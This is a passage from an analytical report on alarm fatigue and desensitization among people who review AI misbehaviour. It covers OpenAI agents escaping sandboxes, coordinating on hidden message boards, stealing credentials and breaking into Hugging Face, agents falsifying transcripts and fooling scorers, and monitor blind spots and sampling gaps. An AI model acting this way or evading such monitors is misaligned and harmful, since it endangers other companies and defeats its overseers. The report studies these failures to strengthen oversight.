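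Gauthier and colleagues also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or worked in technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the usual cut-off for PTSD on a questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one of them. The interviewers still rated moderators' symptoms as more severe, at about 5 points out of 80, compared with almost zero in the other group. Rates of "probable PTSD" based only on questionnaires may therefore be much too high, even if moderation does cause distress.

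### Vigilance and numbness

Distress is only one possible result of repeated exposure. Some people may go numb, and others may become more reactive, which psychologists call sensitization. These reactions should affect a reviewer's work differently:

| Reaction | What it can look like | Likely effect on reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Guilt, low mood, bad sleep | Slower work, or avoiding certain cases |
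| Heightened vigilance | Unwanted memories, seeing danger in ordinary situations | More cases flagged, including harmless ones |
| Numbness | Feeling little about something known to be bad | Fewer serious cases flagged, if judgement follows feeling |

Many moderators describe being vigilant. For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had to view child sexual abuse material. Everyday situations that resembled the material set off intrusive thoughts, and moderators avoided children. One of Zhang's respondents could no longer watch or listen to stories involving severe violence or crimes against children. These people react strongly to things that would hardly trouble most people, the opposite of what the desensitization hypothesis predicts.

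Intrusive memories, however, are weaker evidence of sensitization than they seem. Gauthier's international moderators reported an average of 13 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks, but the moderators in Seattle reported no more than the data labellers and support staff did. The Seattle moderators were more upset by their worst memory, rating it 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the other staff.

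The same person can also be numb and vigilant. The 11 moderators described cynicism and detachment as well as intrusive thoughts, and one of Zhang's interviewees felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Perhaps people learn to switch off their reactions at work but can't control them elsewhere. If so, the way moderators react to a television drama is a poor guide to how they judge the next item in their queue. A single well-being score would hide the difference. According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), researchers don't agree on what to measure.

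Most of these studies also questioned people only once or over a few months. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators for 18 months, but they were in a resilience programme at the time, so any change could come from the programme as well as from the content.

### Whether a blunted reaction makes judgement worse

Feeling less can help people do their jobs. A doctor who winced at every injection would have trouble giving them, and some specialists in moderators' mental health recommend a degree of emotional distance at work. But people who feel less may also judge less accurately.

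The best-known evidence of blunted reactions in professionals comes from brain studies of doctors. Cheng and colleagues (2007) showed doctors and non-doctors short videos of hands and feet being pricked with a needle or touched with a cotton bud. In the non-doctors, seeing the needle activated brain areas that are also active when people feel pain themselves, as *Empathy in Clinical Practice* explains. In the doctors, it instead activated areas involved in attention and self-control.

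Decety and colleagues (2010) then used the same videos while recording electrical activity in the brain, which shows more precisely when a reaction happens. Non-doctors responded about a tenth of a second after the image and again later, while doctors showed neither response. *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* interprets this as a sign that doctors begin controlling their emotions almost immediately, before the sight of pain can upset them.

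Neither experiment shows that years of exposure caused the difference. Doctors know more about needles than other people do, and calmer people may be more likely to choose medicine. *The Influence of Medical Professional Knowledge on Empathy for Pain* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which compared 16 medical students with 16 other students, describes the mechanism as still in dispute. A weaker brain response to a needle also doesn't mean that a doctor would overlook a patient in severe pain.

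Two studies cited in *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses* come closer to measuring judgement. In both, medical practitioners were less accurate than other people at identifying expressions of pain. In signal-detection terms, that could reflect a loss of sensitivity as well as a stricter criterion. This is the clearest link here between a medical career and worse judgement, but the studies don't establish that blunted emotion was the reason, since doctors who suspect some patients of exaggerating might discount what they see in a face.

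Medical students also rate other people's pain lower as they advance through their training, according to *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*. But the senior students' ratings were no lower than those of people with no medical training, and much of the decline arose because the newest students gave unusually high ratings. Beginners may be extra alert to suffering and then return to normal, rather than become desensitized. The same could be true of the nurses in Philadelphia, where those with under a year's experience responded fastest. A newly hired red-teamer is therefore a questionable standard for judging whether an experienced one has become too relaxed.

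In a second experiment, activity in brain areas involved in empathy tracked the intensity of pain less closely among senior students than among untrained people. The two groups had given similar ratings in the first experiment, so a blunted brain response may not always change people's judgments.

The evidence about moderators' judgement is more limited. One of Zhang's interviewees said that being hardened to harmful content "can cloud" their judgement, which is plausible, but one person's opinion doesn't establish it. Pendse's group cites reports that some moderators came to share the fringe views they kept seeing. That would be a serious change in judgement, but one caused by persuasion rather than desensitization.

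Companies could check this without asking moderators how they feel. They often expect moderators to classify more than 95% of items correctly, so they must have some record of each person's errors. Tracking the same moderators' errors over time, so that departures don't distort the result, would show whether they miss serious violations more often as they gain experience. None of the moderator studies described here did this kind of tracking.

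### Graphic content and model misbehaviour

Nearly all of this research is about material that is upsetting in itself, such as child abuse, violence and hate speech. The worry about AI safety staff is that they will get used to models that deceive people or break rules. A transcript of a model falsely reporting that it ran a test, or working around a restriction, may contain only code and a polite sentence. Reviewers need to understand the task to see that anything is wrong, and often nobody has been hurt yet.

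Eight of the nine red-teamers in Zhang's survey had worked with misinformation. But a model that writes a false news story at a tester's request is following instructions, which is a different kind of problem from a model lying to the tester about its own actions. A person could become used to one without becoming used to the other.

Mood surveys are unlikely to detect desensitization to deception by AI models. A model's false report might not upset a new reviewer, who could give the same survey answer three years later after coming to regard false reports as trivial. Early social media moderators followed a rule that Gillespie's group quotes as "Feel bad? Take it down". That rule becomes less reliable as people get numb to graphic content, but with deceptive models it could fail from a reviewer's first day because the deception may not feel bad to begin with.

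The evidence of sensitization doesn't carry over well either. Moderators have intrusive thoughts about abused children, and there is little reason to expect the same from someone who reads about a model tampering with its test scores. Red-teamers who deal only with this kind of misbehaviour may therefore avoid much of the distress that moderators report, but they may also lack moderators' heightened vigilance.

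How much people worry about a deceptive model depends heavily on what they believe it could lead to. Someone who has seen hundreds of models cheat on tests without serious consequences has learned that cheating is common and, so far, mostly harmless in tests, so they can reasonably be less surprised by the next case. This change in belief could look like desensitization even if the person's emotions had never been involved. They would still be wrong to conclude that the same behaviour matters equally little in a more capable model with access to real systems.

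The moral repetition effect is closer to the situation of AI safety staff than anything in the research on moderators, because participants read plain descriptions of wrongdoing. However, the effect was small, and the wrongdoers were people and companies rather than AI systems. Some AI safety staff have resigned or warned the public about their employers, so they at least haven't stopped caring, but colleagues who had stopped caring would be much less likely to attract attention.

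## The alerts OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. In the seven weeks before the break-in, people at OpenAI noticed agents misbehaving on three occasions, and each time similar work continued or soon restarted. The case is probably the best documented of its kind, but OpenAI has published far more about what the agents did than about what its staff thought.

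### What staff noticed, and when

The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in software and exploit them. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal server, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

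The messages began in May among models in training. An agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found these notes and added their own.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What staff noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
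| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the run and found the messages. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew of, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
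| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and found leaked Hugging Face credentials | No reported alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported alert |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood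 Research, an AI safety organisation.

Acting on the May sighting might have prevented the most harm. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model that could read the messages earlier agents had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI's researchers. This model apparently led the later attack. OpenAI had about two weeks after the sighting to clear the messages and close the route to the internet before this training began. By the time of the June alert, the model had already trained with access to the messages.

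### Why nobody noticed the break-in itself

Alarm fatigue can't explain why staff missed the attack on 11 to 13 July, because no published account mentions an alert on those days. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. They covered most internal coding work and many training runs, but not these tests. The attack resembles the Massachusetts cases in which patients' monitors never sounded a critical alarm, because nobody at OpenAI could have responded.

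Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is a fair description of the attack itself, but on 27 June a tool did raise an alert, and people investigated it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post published with the technical report, states that the company's current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI tuned the monitors it used in its investigation to catch this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the incident is an easy test for them. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders who investigated it found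 the message board.

### Which explanation fits

#### Overload

Responders investigated the June alert and correctly identified its source, so overload didn't cause them to miss it. But they may have been too busy to think about what they had found. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, when a company usually has fewer people on call. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its responders were handling, so nobody outside the company can tell whether workload affected their response.

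#### A legitimate-looking cause

A test that asks agents to hack will set off security tools. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed would call such an alert a benign trigger, and responders who trace a network scan to a hacking test have an innocent explanation for it. If earlier tests had caused similar alerts, the responders would also have had reason to discount this one.

However, the innocent explanation covered only part of the evidence. ExploitGym required agents to attack a practice target, but not to talk to one another or use the package server to move through OpenAI's network, and the responders had found signs of both. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study faced a similar problem when they dismissed alerts from their organisation's own vulnerability scanner, because a program that is allowed to hack may still be attacking the wrong target.

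Discounting also can't fully explain the decision to let the run continue, because these responders had checked the alert and it was correct. They then decided that it didn't justify stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't say why. They may have thought that the sandbox would hold, or that they needed a stronger reason to interrupt an expensive test.

#### Unclear rules for escalation

An internal team saw agents exchanging messages in May, and responders found the message board in June. But when the server failed on 4 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or of what the agents' communication meant, according to OpenAI.

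This helps explain why the July fixes were so narrow. Responders treated the episode as a break-in through faulty software, so they closed the faults, told the software's maker about one of them and let the tests restart. That would have been sensible after a one-off intrusion, but the agents were still looking for ways out, and they had internet access again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A leader who knew about the messages might have asked why so many separate agents were using the same tricks.

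OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. It is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Security practitioners quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly recommend clear thresholds for when an agent's unexpected behaviour counts as an incident.

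Missing rules are the explanation with the most direct support, but that support comes from OpenAI. A company may find this explanation the most comfortable to offer, because it can write new rules more easily than it can change what its staff consider normal. If the explanation is right, the May team and the June responders should say, when asked, that they thought the behaviour was serious but didn't know whom to tell or lacked the authority to stop it, though nobody has published such an account.

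#### Desensitization

The May sighting is the best place to look for desensitization, because the team saw the behaviour itself and not just an alert that might be false. OpenAI's staff had also seen plenty of misbehaving models. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing, and its later review found that cheating became more frequent during the training runs that led to the attack. Someone who regularly sees models cheat could come to think of an unauthorised message or web request as one more example.

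However, a newcomer might not have been alarmed either, because an agent's note asking for a missing file isn't upsetting, and in May nobody had yet seen such notes lead to a break-in. To show desensitization, researchers would have to find out whether the same people would have taken the sighting more seriously a year earlier. OpenAI hasn't published who was on the team, how often they had seen similar behaviour, or whether they reported it, so it's unclear whether they had become desensitized.

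A later incident suggests that knowing what an alert could mean makes a large difference to how staff respond. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, security tools at the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. By then, people in the field knew how serious such an alert could be. If staff had been slow earlier because they didn't understand the danger, news of the attack should have made them faster, whereas a lasting loss of concern would be harder to reverse. But the comparison is loose, because the institute's staff are not the people who received the earlier alerts. A shocking event may also sharpen people's attention for a while, as a patient's death did for the nurse in Taiwan.

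#### Concealment by the agents

The agents don't seem to have been hiding from staff. Many wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer so that it wouldn't mark them down for cheating. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

Future reviewers may not be able to trust the transcripts they read. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, for example by making it look as if the agent had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use.

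### What investigators and critics concluded

The independent investigation can't establish why staff let the agents continue. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later, according to METR (2026). OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings about the agents are therefore fairly independent, but almost everything known about the staff comes from OpenAI.

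OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter post that they "should have". Under the first wording, the June decision could still have been reasonable at the time, but the second is an admission that staff, or the process they followed, got it wrong.

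Outside critics have mostly been harsher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Jake Williams, a practitioner quoted by IANS, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI didn't add monitoring after learning that agents were exploiting the package server. This criticism is persuasive because it doesn't depend on hindsight about Hugging Face or on what the responders felt. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken over the server once, which was reason enough to watch it closely.

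A nonprofit argues in a lawsuit that OpenAI knew hundreds of rogue agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In a second lawsuit, filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public. OpenAI replied that the state was targeting a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). These are allegations, and different people at OpenAI knew different things. Some employees knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. On OpenAI's account, the leaders who approved the July response didn't know about the communication, and nobody at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

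As with hospital deaths, everyone now knows which alert mattered, but nobody has published how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff were right to let pass. The June decision would look like an ordinary mistake if hacking tests had set off 500 network alerts that year and 499 were harmless, but it would be much harder to defend if the tests had set off only three.

### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI set its monitors to page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

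Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alert is wrong, whereas in June responders let the run continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it.

The change matters most for unclear cases. Suppose responders receive 100 severe alerts and, within half an hour, can show that 80 are false and five are real, but can't resolve the other 15. Those 15 runs would keep going if the default were to continue, but the new rule pauses them. If only one of the 15 alerts is real, the company has paused 14 runs unnecessarily, which is still worthwhile if letting the real one continue would do more harm than those 14 pauses. Losing half a day of a test run is far less harmful than a break-in at another company, so pausing seems sensible for severe alerts. It would be much less sensible for minor ones, which are more common and involve less harm.

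In signal-detection terms, the rule lowers responders' criterion without making them any better at telling serious cases from harmless ones. It should still help whichever explanation for a weak response is right:

- An overloaded responder who can't finish checking an alert in time should pause the run. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.
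- A responder who discounts alerts because most are false still has to show that this particular one is false.
- A desensitized responder has to decide whether the alert is correct, which depends less on feelings than deciding how bad the behaviour is.

The rule might have limited the damage on 19 July. The security alert came at 12:03 UTC, shortly after five in the morning in California. If the rule had applied to that alert, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33 unless they could show the alert was false. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

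Whether the rule would have changed the outcome in June depends on what counts as a false positive. The June alert was correct, because an agent had scanned the network. If "false positive" means only an alert about something that didn't happen, responders would have had to pause the run. But many security analysts also use the term for correct alerts with a legitimate cause. A responder who did so could have traced the scan to ExploitGym, called the alert a false positive and let the run continue, all within half an hour. OpenAI could close this loophole by requiring responders to identify the test that caused the alert and also show that the agent stayed within its permissions.

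The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, so it doesn't help when the system rates an alert too low, as it might with a network scan during a hacking test. As in a SOC, responders will probably hear more about needless interruptions than about missed problems. If researchers complain often enough, responders could start to call doubtful alerts false, or managers could narrow the definition of "severe". The company would then gradually return to letting runs continue by default, even though no one had changed the rule.

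### Whether AI companies' staff are still alarmed

Other events in 2026 suggest that many people at AI companies still take misbehaving models seriously. Shortly before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had taken another internal model offline. The model had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but it spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. OpenAI wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong and later let staff use the model again under closer monitoring.

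That model bypassed its restrictions to reach the internet, much as the agents did in May and June, but this time staff stopped it. They probably responded differently because the withdrawn model was doing ordinary research and had no reason to hack anything, so its behaviour had no innocent explanation. OpenAI was also monitoring its use, and the public post left little doubt about what had happened. A general loss of concern at OpenAI would not explain the different response.

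Several people at OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had left the company "shocked and unsettled", according to The Information's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* (2026). OpenAI then paused some training, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. In September it shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

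Shelving a model is costly, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement is. But it shows how the company responded, not how its reviewers judge individual cases. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by September, so even indifferent managers would have had good reasons to avoid a second scandal. A model can also fail a test with a fixed pass mark even if the testers don't find its behaviour worrying. Such standards may protect a company against desensitization, but they also make its decisions a poor measure of how worried its staff are.

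In late July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies released an open letter, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

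These people clearly aren't indifferent to the dangers of AI, but they may not be typical of those who review model behaviour. Suppose 100 reviewers start out equally worried, and after two years 50 are more worried and 50 less. If ten of the more worried ones resign publicly, outsiders see ten alarmed reviewers and no desensitized ones, even though the share of more worried reviewers inside the company has fallen from 50% to 44% (40 of the remaining 90).

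The others' silence is hard to interpret. Some may be just as worried but think they can do more good by staying, or may not want to risk their jobs. Others may have considered the same evidence and concluded that the risk is lower. The letter's signatories included AI company employees in general, and there is no published count of how many read transcripts or handle alerts.

Even a reviewer who did sign could have become desensitized to everyday misbehaviour, because worrying about what AI might do in ten years is different from reacting to the fortieth agent this month that tried to get around a restriction. The Dutch nurses considered urgent alarms clinically relevant and still left most of them unanswered for at least 90 seconds. A reviewer could similarly believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still close a transcript that should have gone to someone with the authority to stop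 the run.

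## How many alerts AI developers' reviewers see, and how their judgement could be tested

In the routine review of AI agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic, about seven flagged cases a day reach a person at each company. That is far fewer than nurses and security analysts see, because other AI models do nearly all the reading. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how busy its responders were before the Hugging Face break-in.

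### From monitor to reviewer

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the chain of monitor, filter and human reviewer "offline monitoring" because people see an action only after the agent has taken it.

Anthropic's monitors don't cover everything. The table gives the sampling rates from the company's 186-page August 2026 risk report, as summarized by a security blogger in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One monitor checks only what the model wrote, and the other also checks what came before it.

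| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by models in common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Reasoning in other requests that involve tools | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other requests that involve tools | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

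A low sampling rate matters less for a long task. If Anthropic samples each request separately at the 0.2% rate, a task with one request has a 1 in 500 chance of being inspected, while a task with 1,000 requests has an 86% chance of having at least one inspected. Even so, according to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate. In another incident, an agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

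After the filter removes false positives, about 50 transcripts a week go to researchers in AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to misbehave.

In March 2026, OpenAI had one AI monitor that sent the more severe cases to a person, and it has since added stages. The system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has four automated layers before the human response: probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. If each layer passes on only part of what it receives, people will get fewer false alarms, but a real problem could also be missed at more points.

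### About seven cases a day

In its first five months, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of transcripts, and none at the highest severity, according to IT Brief UK. The moderate alerts averaged between six and seven a day, and Anthropic's 50 a week is about seven a day. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, OpenAI's monitor raised one moderate alert per 30,000 transcripts.

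| Setting | Alarms or cases per day |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderate alerts, all reviewers together | 7 |
| Anthropic's filtered transcripts, all reviewers together | 7 |
| Heart ward at Boston Medical Center after its alarm cuts, per patient | 50 |
| Intensive care in San Francisco, per nurse with two patients, in a 12-hour shift | 187 |
| Security centre with 5,000 alerts a day and 20 analysts, per analyst | 250 |

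These reviewers are therefore unlikely to suffer the kind of overload nurses describe. But a transcript takes much longer to check than a bedside monitor. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs 40 minutes to read a transcript of 10,000 words, so 50 would take 33 hours, nearly a full working week for one person. If the transcripts averaged 100,000 words, the same 50 would occupy eight people for about a week. The filter's summaries save most of that time if reviewers trust them. The reviewers at Anthropic are also researchers, who presumably have other work.

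Averages hide bursts as well. Seven alerts a day could mean two on most days and 40 when someone starts a new hacking test.

Anthropic's earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview also gave a load of around 50 transcripts a week. The number may have stayed steady because the amount of suspicious behaviour hasn't changed, or because Anthropic sets the filter to produce about as many cases as its researchers can read. In the second case, any excess suspicious transcripts would never reach the reviewers, who would feel no busier.

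Red-teamers and evaluators have less protection from overload, because reading transcripts is a large part of their job and nobody limits them to seven a day. People reviewed 2,690 runs by hand for METR's dataset. If each took half an hour, the work would take one person 1,345 hours, or most of a working year.

For incident reviewers, the more plausible danger is that they will discount alerts, not that they will be overloaded, because so many alerts come from red-teaming. A reviewer who sees only seven cases a day can still learn to expect a colleague's test, though it would take longer than at 700 a day.

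### What filtering changes

Anthropic's search for past security incidents is an extreme example of filtering. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which models had broken into real systems. The search missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

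Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, which included many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 1.9% of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts and found the four known incidents but no others as severe.

People couldn't have done the second stage, which would have taken about 400 of them a full year at five minutes per transcript. They would also have had good reason to discount the flags, since the four incidents involved only seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, one flag in 1.3 million pointed to an incident. An AI model that starts afresh with each transcript doesn't get bored or learn to expect false alarms.

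An automated monitor can, however, make the same mistake every time. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, and they missed the one it considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A tired human reviewer might have made this mistake too, but another reviewer might not have, whereas copies of one monitor are likely to make the same one.

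Finding all four known incidents among 481 million transcripts is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

Filtering also moves some human judgement to an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide which kinds of flag are common false positives and set the software to remove them. Those decisions carry the same risk as security analysts' blanket suppression rules. Testing only the reviewers wouldn't detect a bad filtering decision.

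Anthropic has since fully automated the decision to stop attempts to escape during tests. Its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches tests in real time. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. As with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the default is to stop, so a slow or indifferent response does less harm.

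### Flags that never reached anyone

Reviewers can also see few alerts because the system that sends them has failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological content were off for the contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had disabled logging as well as blocking, so flagged conversations were neither recorded nor sent to reviewers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The failure affected about 133 million exchanges and roughly 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted.

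Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the others came from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to ai.rud.is.

If the original filters had flagged the same transcripts and the logging had worked, reviewers would have received fewer than four a day. About 95% would have come from Anthropic's staff or from red-teamers, which could also teach reviewers that flags don't matter. But inattention didn't cause this failure, and training wouldn't have prevented it.

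Alarm fatigue was also not the reason that the break-ins during hacking tests went unnoticed. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest of the first three happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, until Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth happened in January and took about seven months to find. According to the letter, there was nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

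If engineers had sent one obviously dangerous test conversation through the contractors' system each week and checked for a flag, they would have found the contractor problem in the first week, because no flag would have arrived.

### Seeded test cases

The same method can test people, and airports have used it on baggage screeners for many years. Real bombs almost never come through a checkpoint, so a manager might never learn from real cases whether a particular screener would notice one. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It then notifies screeners that the item was fake, whether they reported it or missed it. The airport can calculate a hit rate for each screener, and screeners learn about their misses, which rarely happens in their ordinary work.

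An AI company could do this by placing a few test cases among the 50 transcripts that its reviewers read each week. Each test case would show serious misbehaviour and have the same kind of summary as the other transcripts. If a reviewer escalated one, the software would intercept it and reveal that it was a test before a senior colleague spent an afternoon on it.

AI companies already have much of the material. OpenAI and Anthropic both write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of harmful things a misaligned model might do, to check whether their monitors flag them. GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

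- the share of model output that they monitor, for each kind of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

Outsiders can't currently work out how well the whole process performs. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters may discard some of those alerts before anyone reads them. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees had noticed independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

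Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks caught. Suppose a company monitors 50% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks it reads, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. The company would then catch 32% of attacks. If the reviewers became less responsive and escalated only 70%, it would catch 25%. If they still escalated 90% and the company monitored everything, it would catch 65%. In this example, incomplete monitoring causes the company to miss far more attacks than a large drop in reviewers' responsiveness does.

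According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company expects to release a new one every three to six months, so it could publish these numbers there regularly. Companies should also publish how often reviewers escalate harmless cases, which GovAI's list leaves out. A team that escalated every transcript would score 100% on synthetic attacks, and without the figure for harmless cases nobody can calculate d′ or c.

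Seeding also has practical problems. GovAI warns that the results are informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Reviewers who can spot a synthetic transcript by its style will do well on the test without being any better at catching real cases. Many reviewers would immediately recognise the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, because Anthropic has published it in full. Very blatant cases are also useless for measuring a decline in judgement, since even a jaded reviewer would escalate them.

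Seeding test cases also changes how reviewers judge. Adding five seeded cases to 50 real ones would make serious cases much more common than before, which should make reviewers more willing to call a case serious. This may well be a benefit while the seeding continues, but the results would overstate how well a team without seeded cases performs. On the other hand, every revealed test gives the reviewer one more reason to think the next alarming transcript is a test. A company should require reviewers to treat each case as real until the software tells them otherwise.

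### A worked example

Suppose a company seeds both serious and harmless cases, and compares a reviewer's first year with the third:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases escalated | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless cases escalated | 10% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| c | 0 | 0.76 |

These values come from the earlier formulas, with z(70%) = 0.52 and z(2%) = −2.05. The reviewer can tell serious cases from harmless ones as well as before, but now needs more evidence to escalate.

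The reviewer would be missing more serious cases, but colleagues would probably think the reviewer had improved. Suppose the reviewer reads 2,600 real transcripts a year, of which 26 are serious. In the first year, the reviewer escalates about 23 serious cases and 257 harmless ones, so only 8% of the escalations matter. In the third year, the reviewer escalates about 18 serious cases and 51 harmless ones, so 26% matter. The people who handle escalations waste much less time, but they don't see that the reviewer now closes eight serious cases a year without escalating them, instead of three.

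The change means the reviewer avoids about 206 needless escalations but misses about five additional serious cases, so it does harm overall if missing a serious case is more than about 40 times as bad as escalating a harmless one. That is probably not true when a model is rude to a tester, but it clearly is when an agent is breaking into another company.

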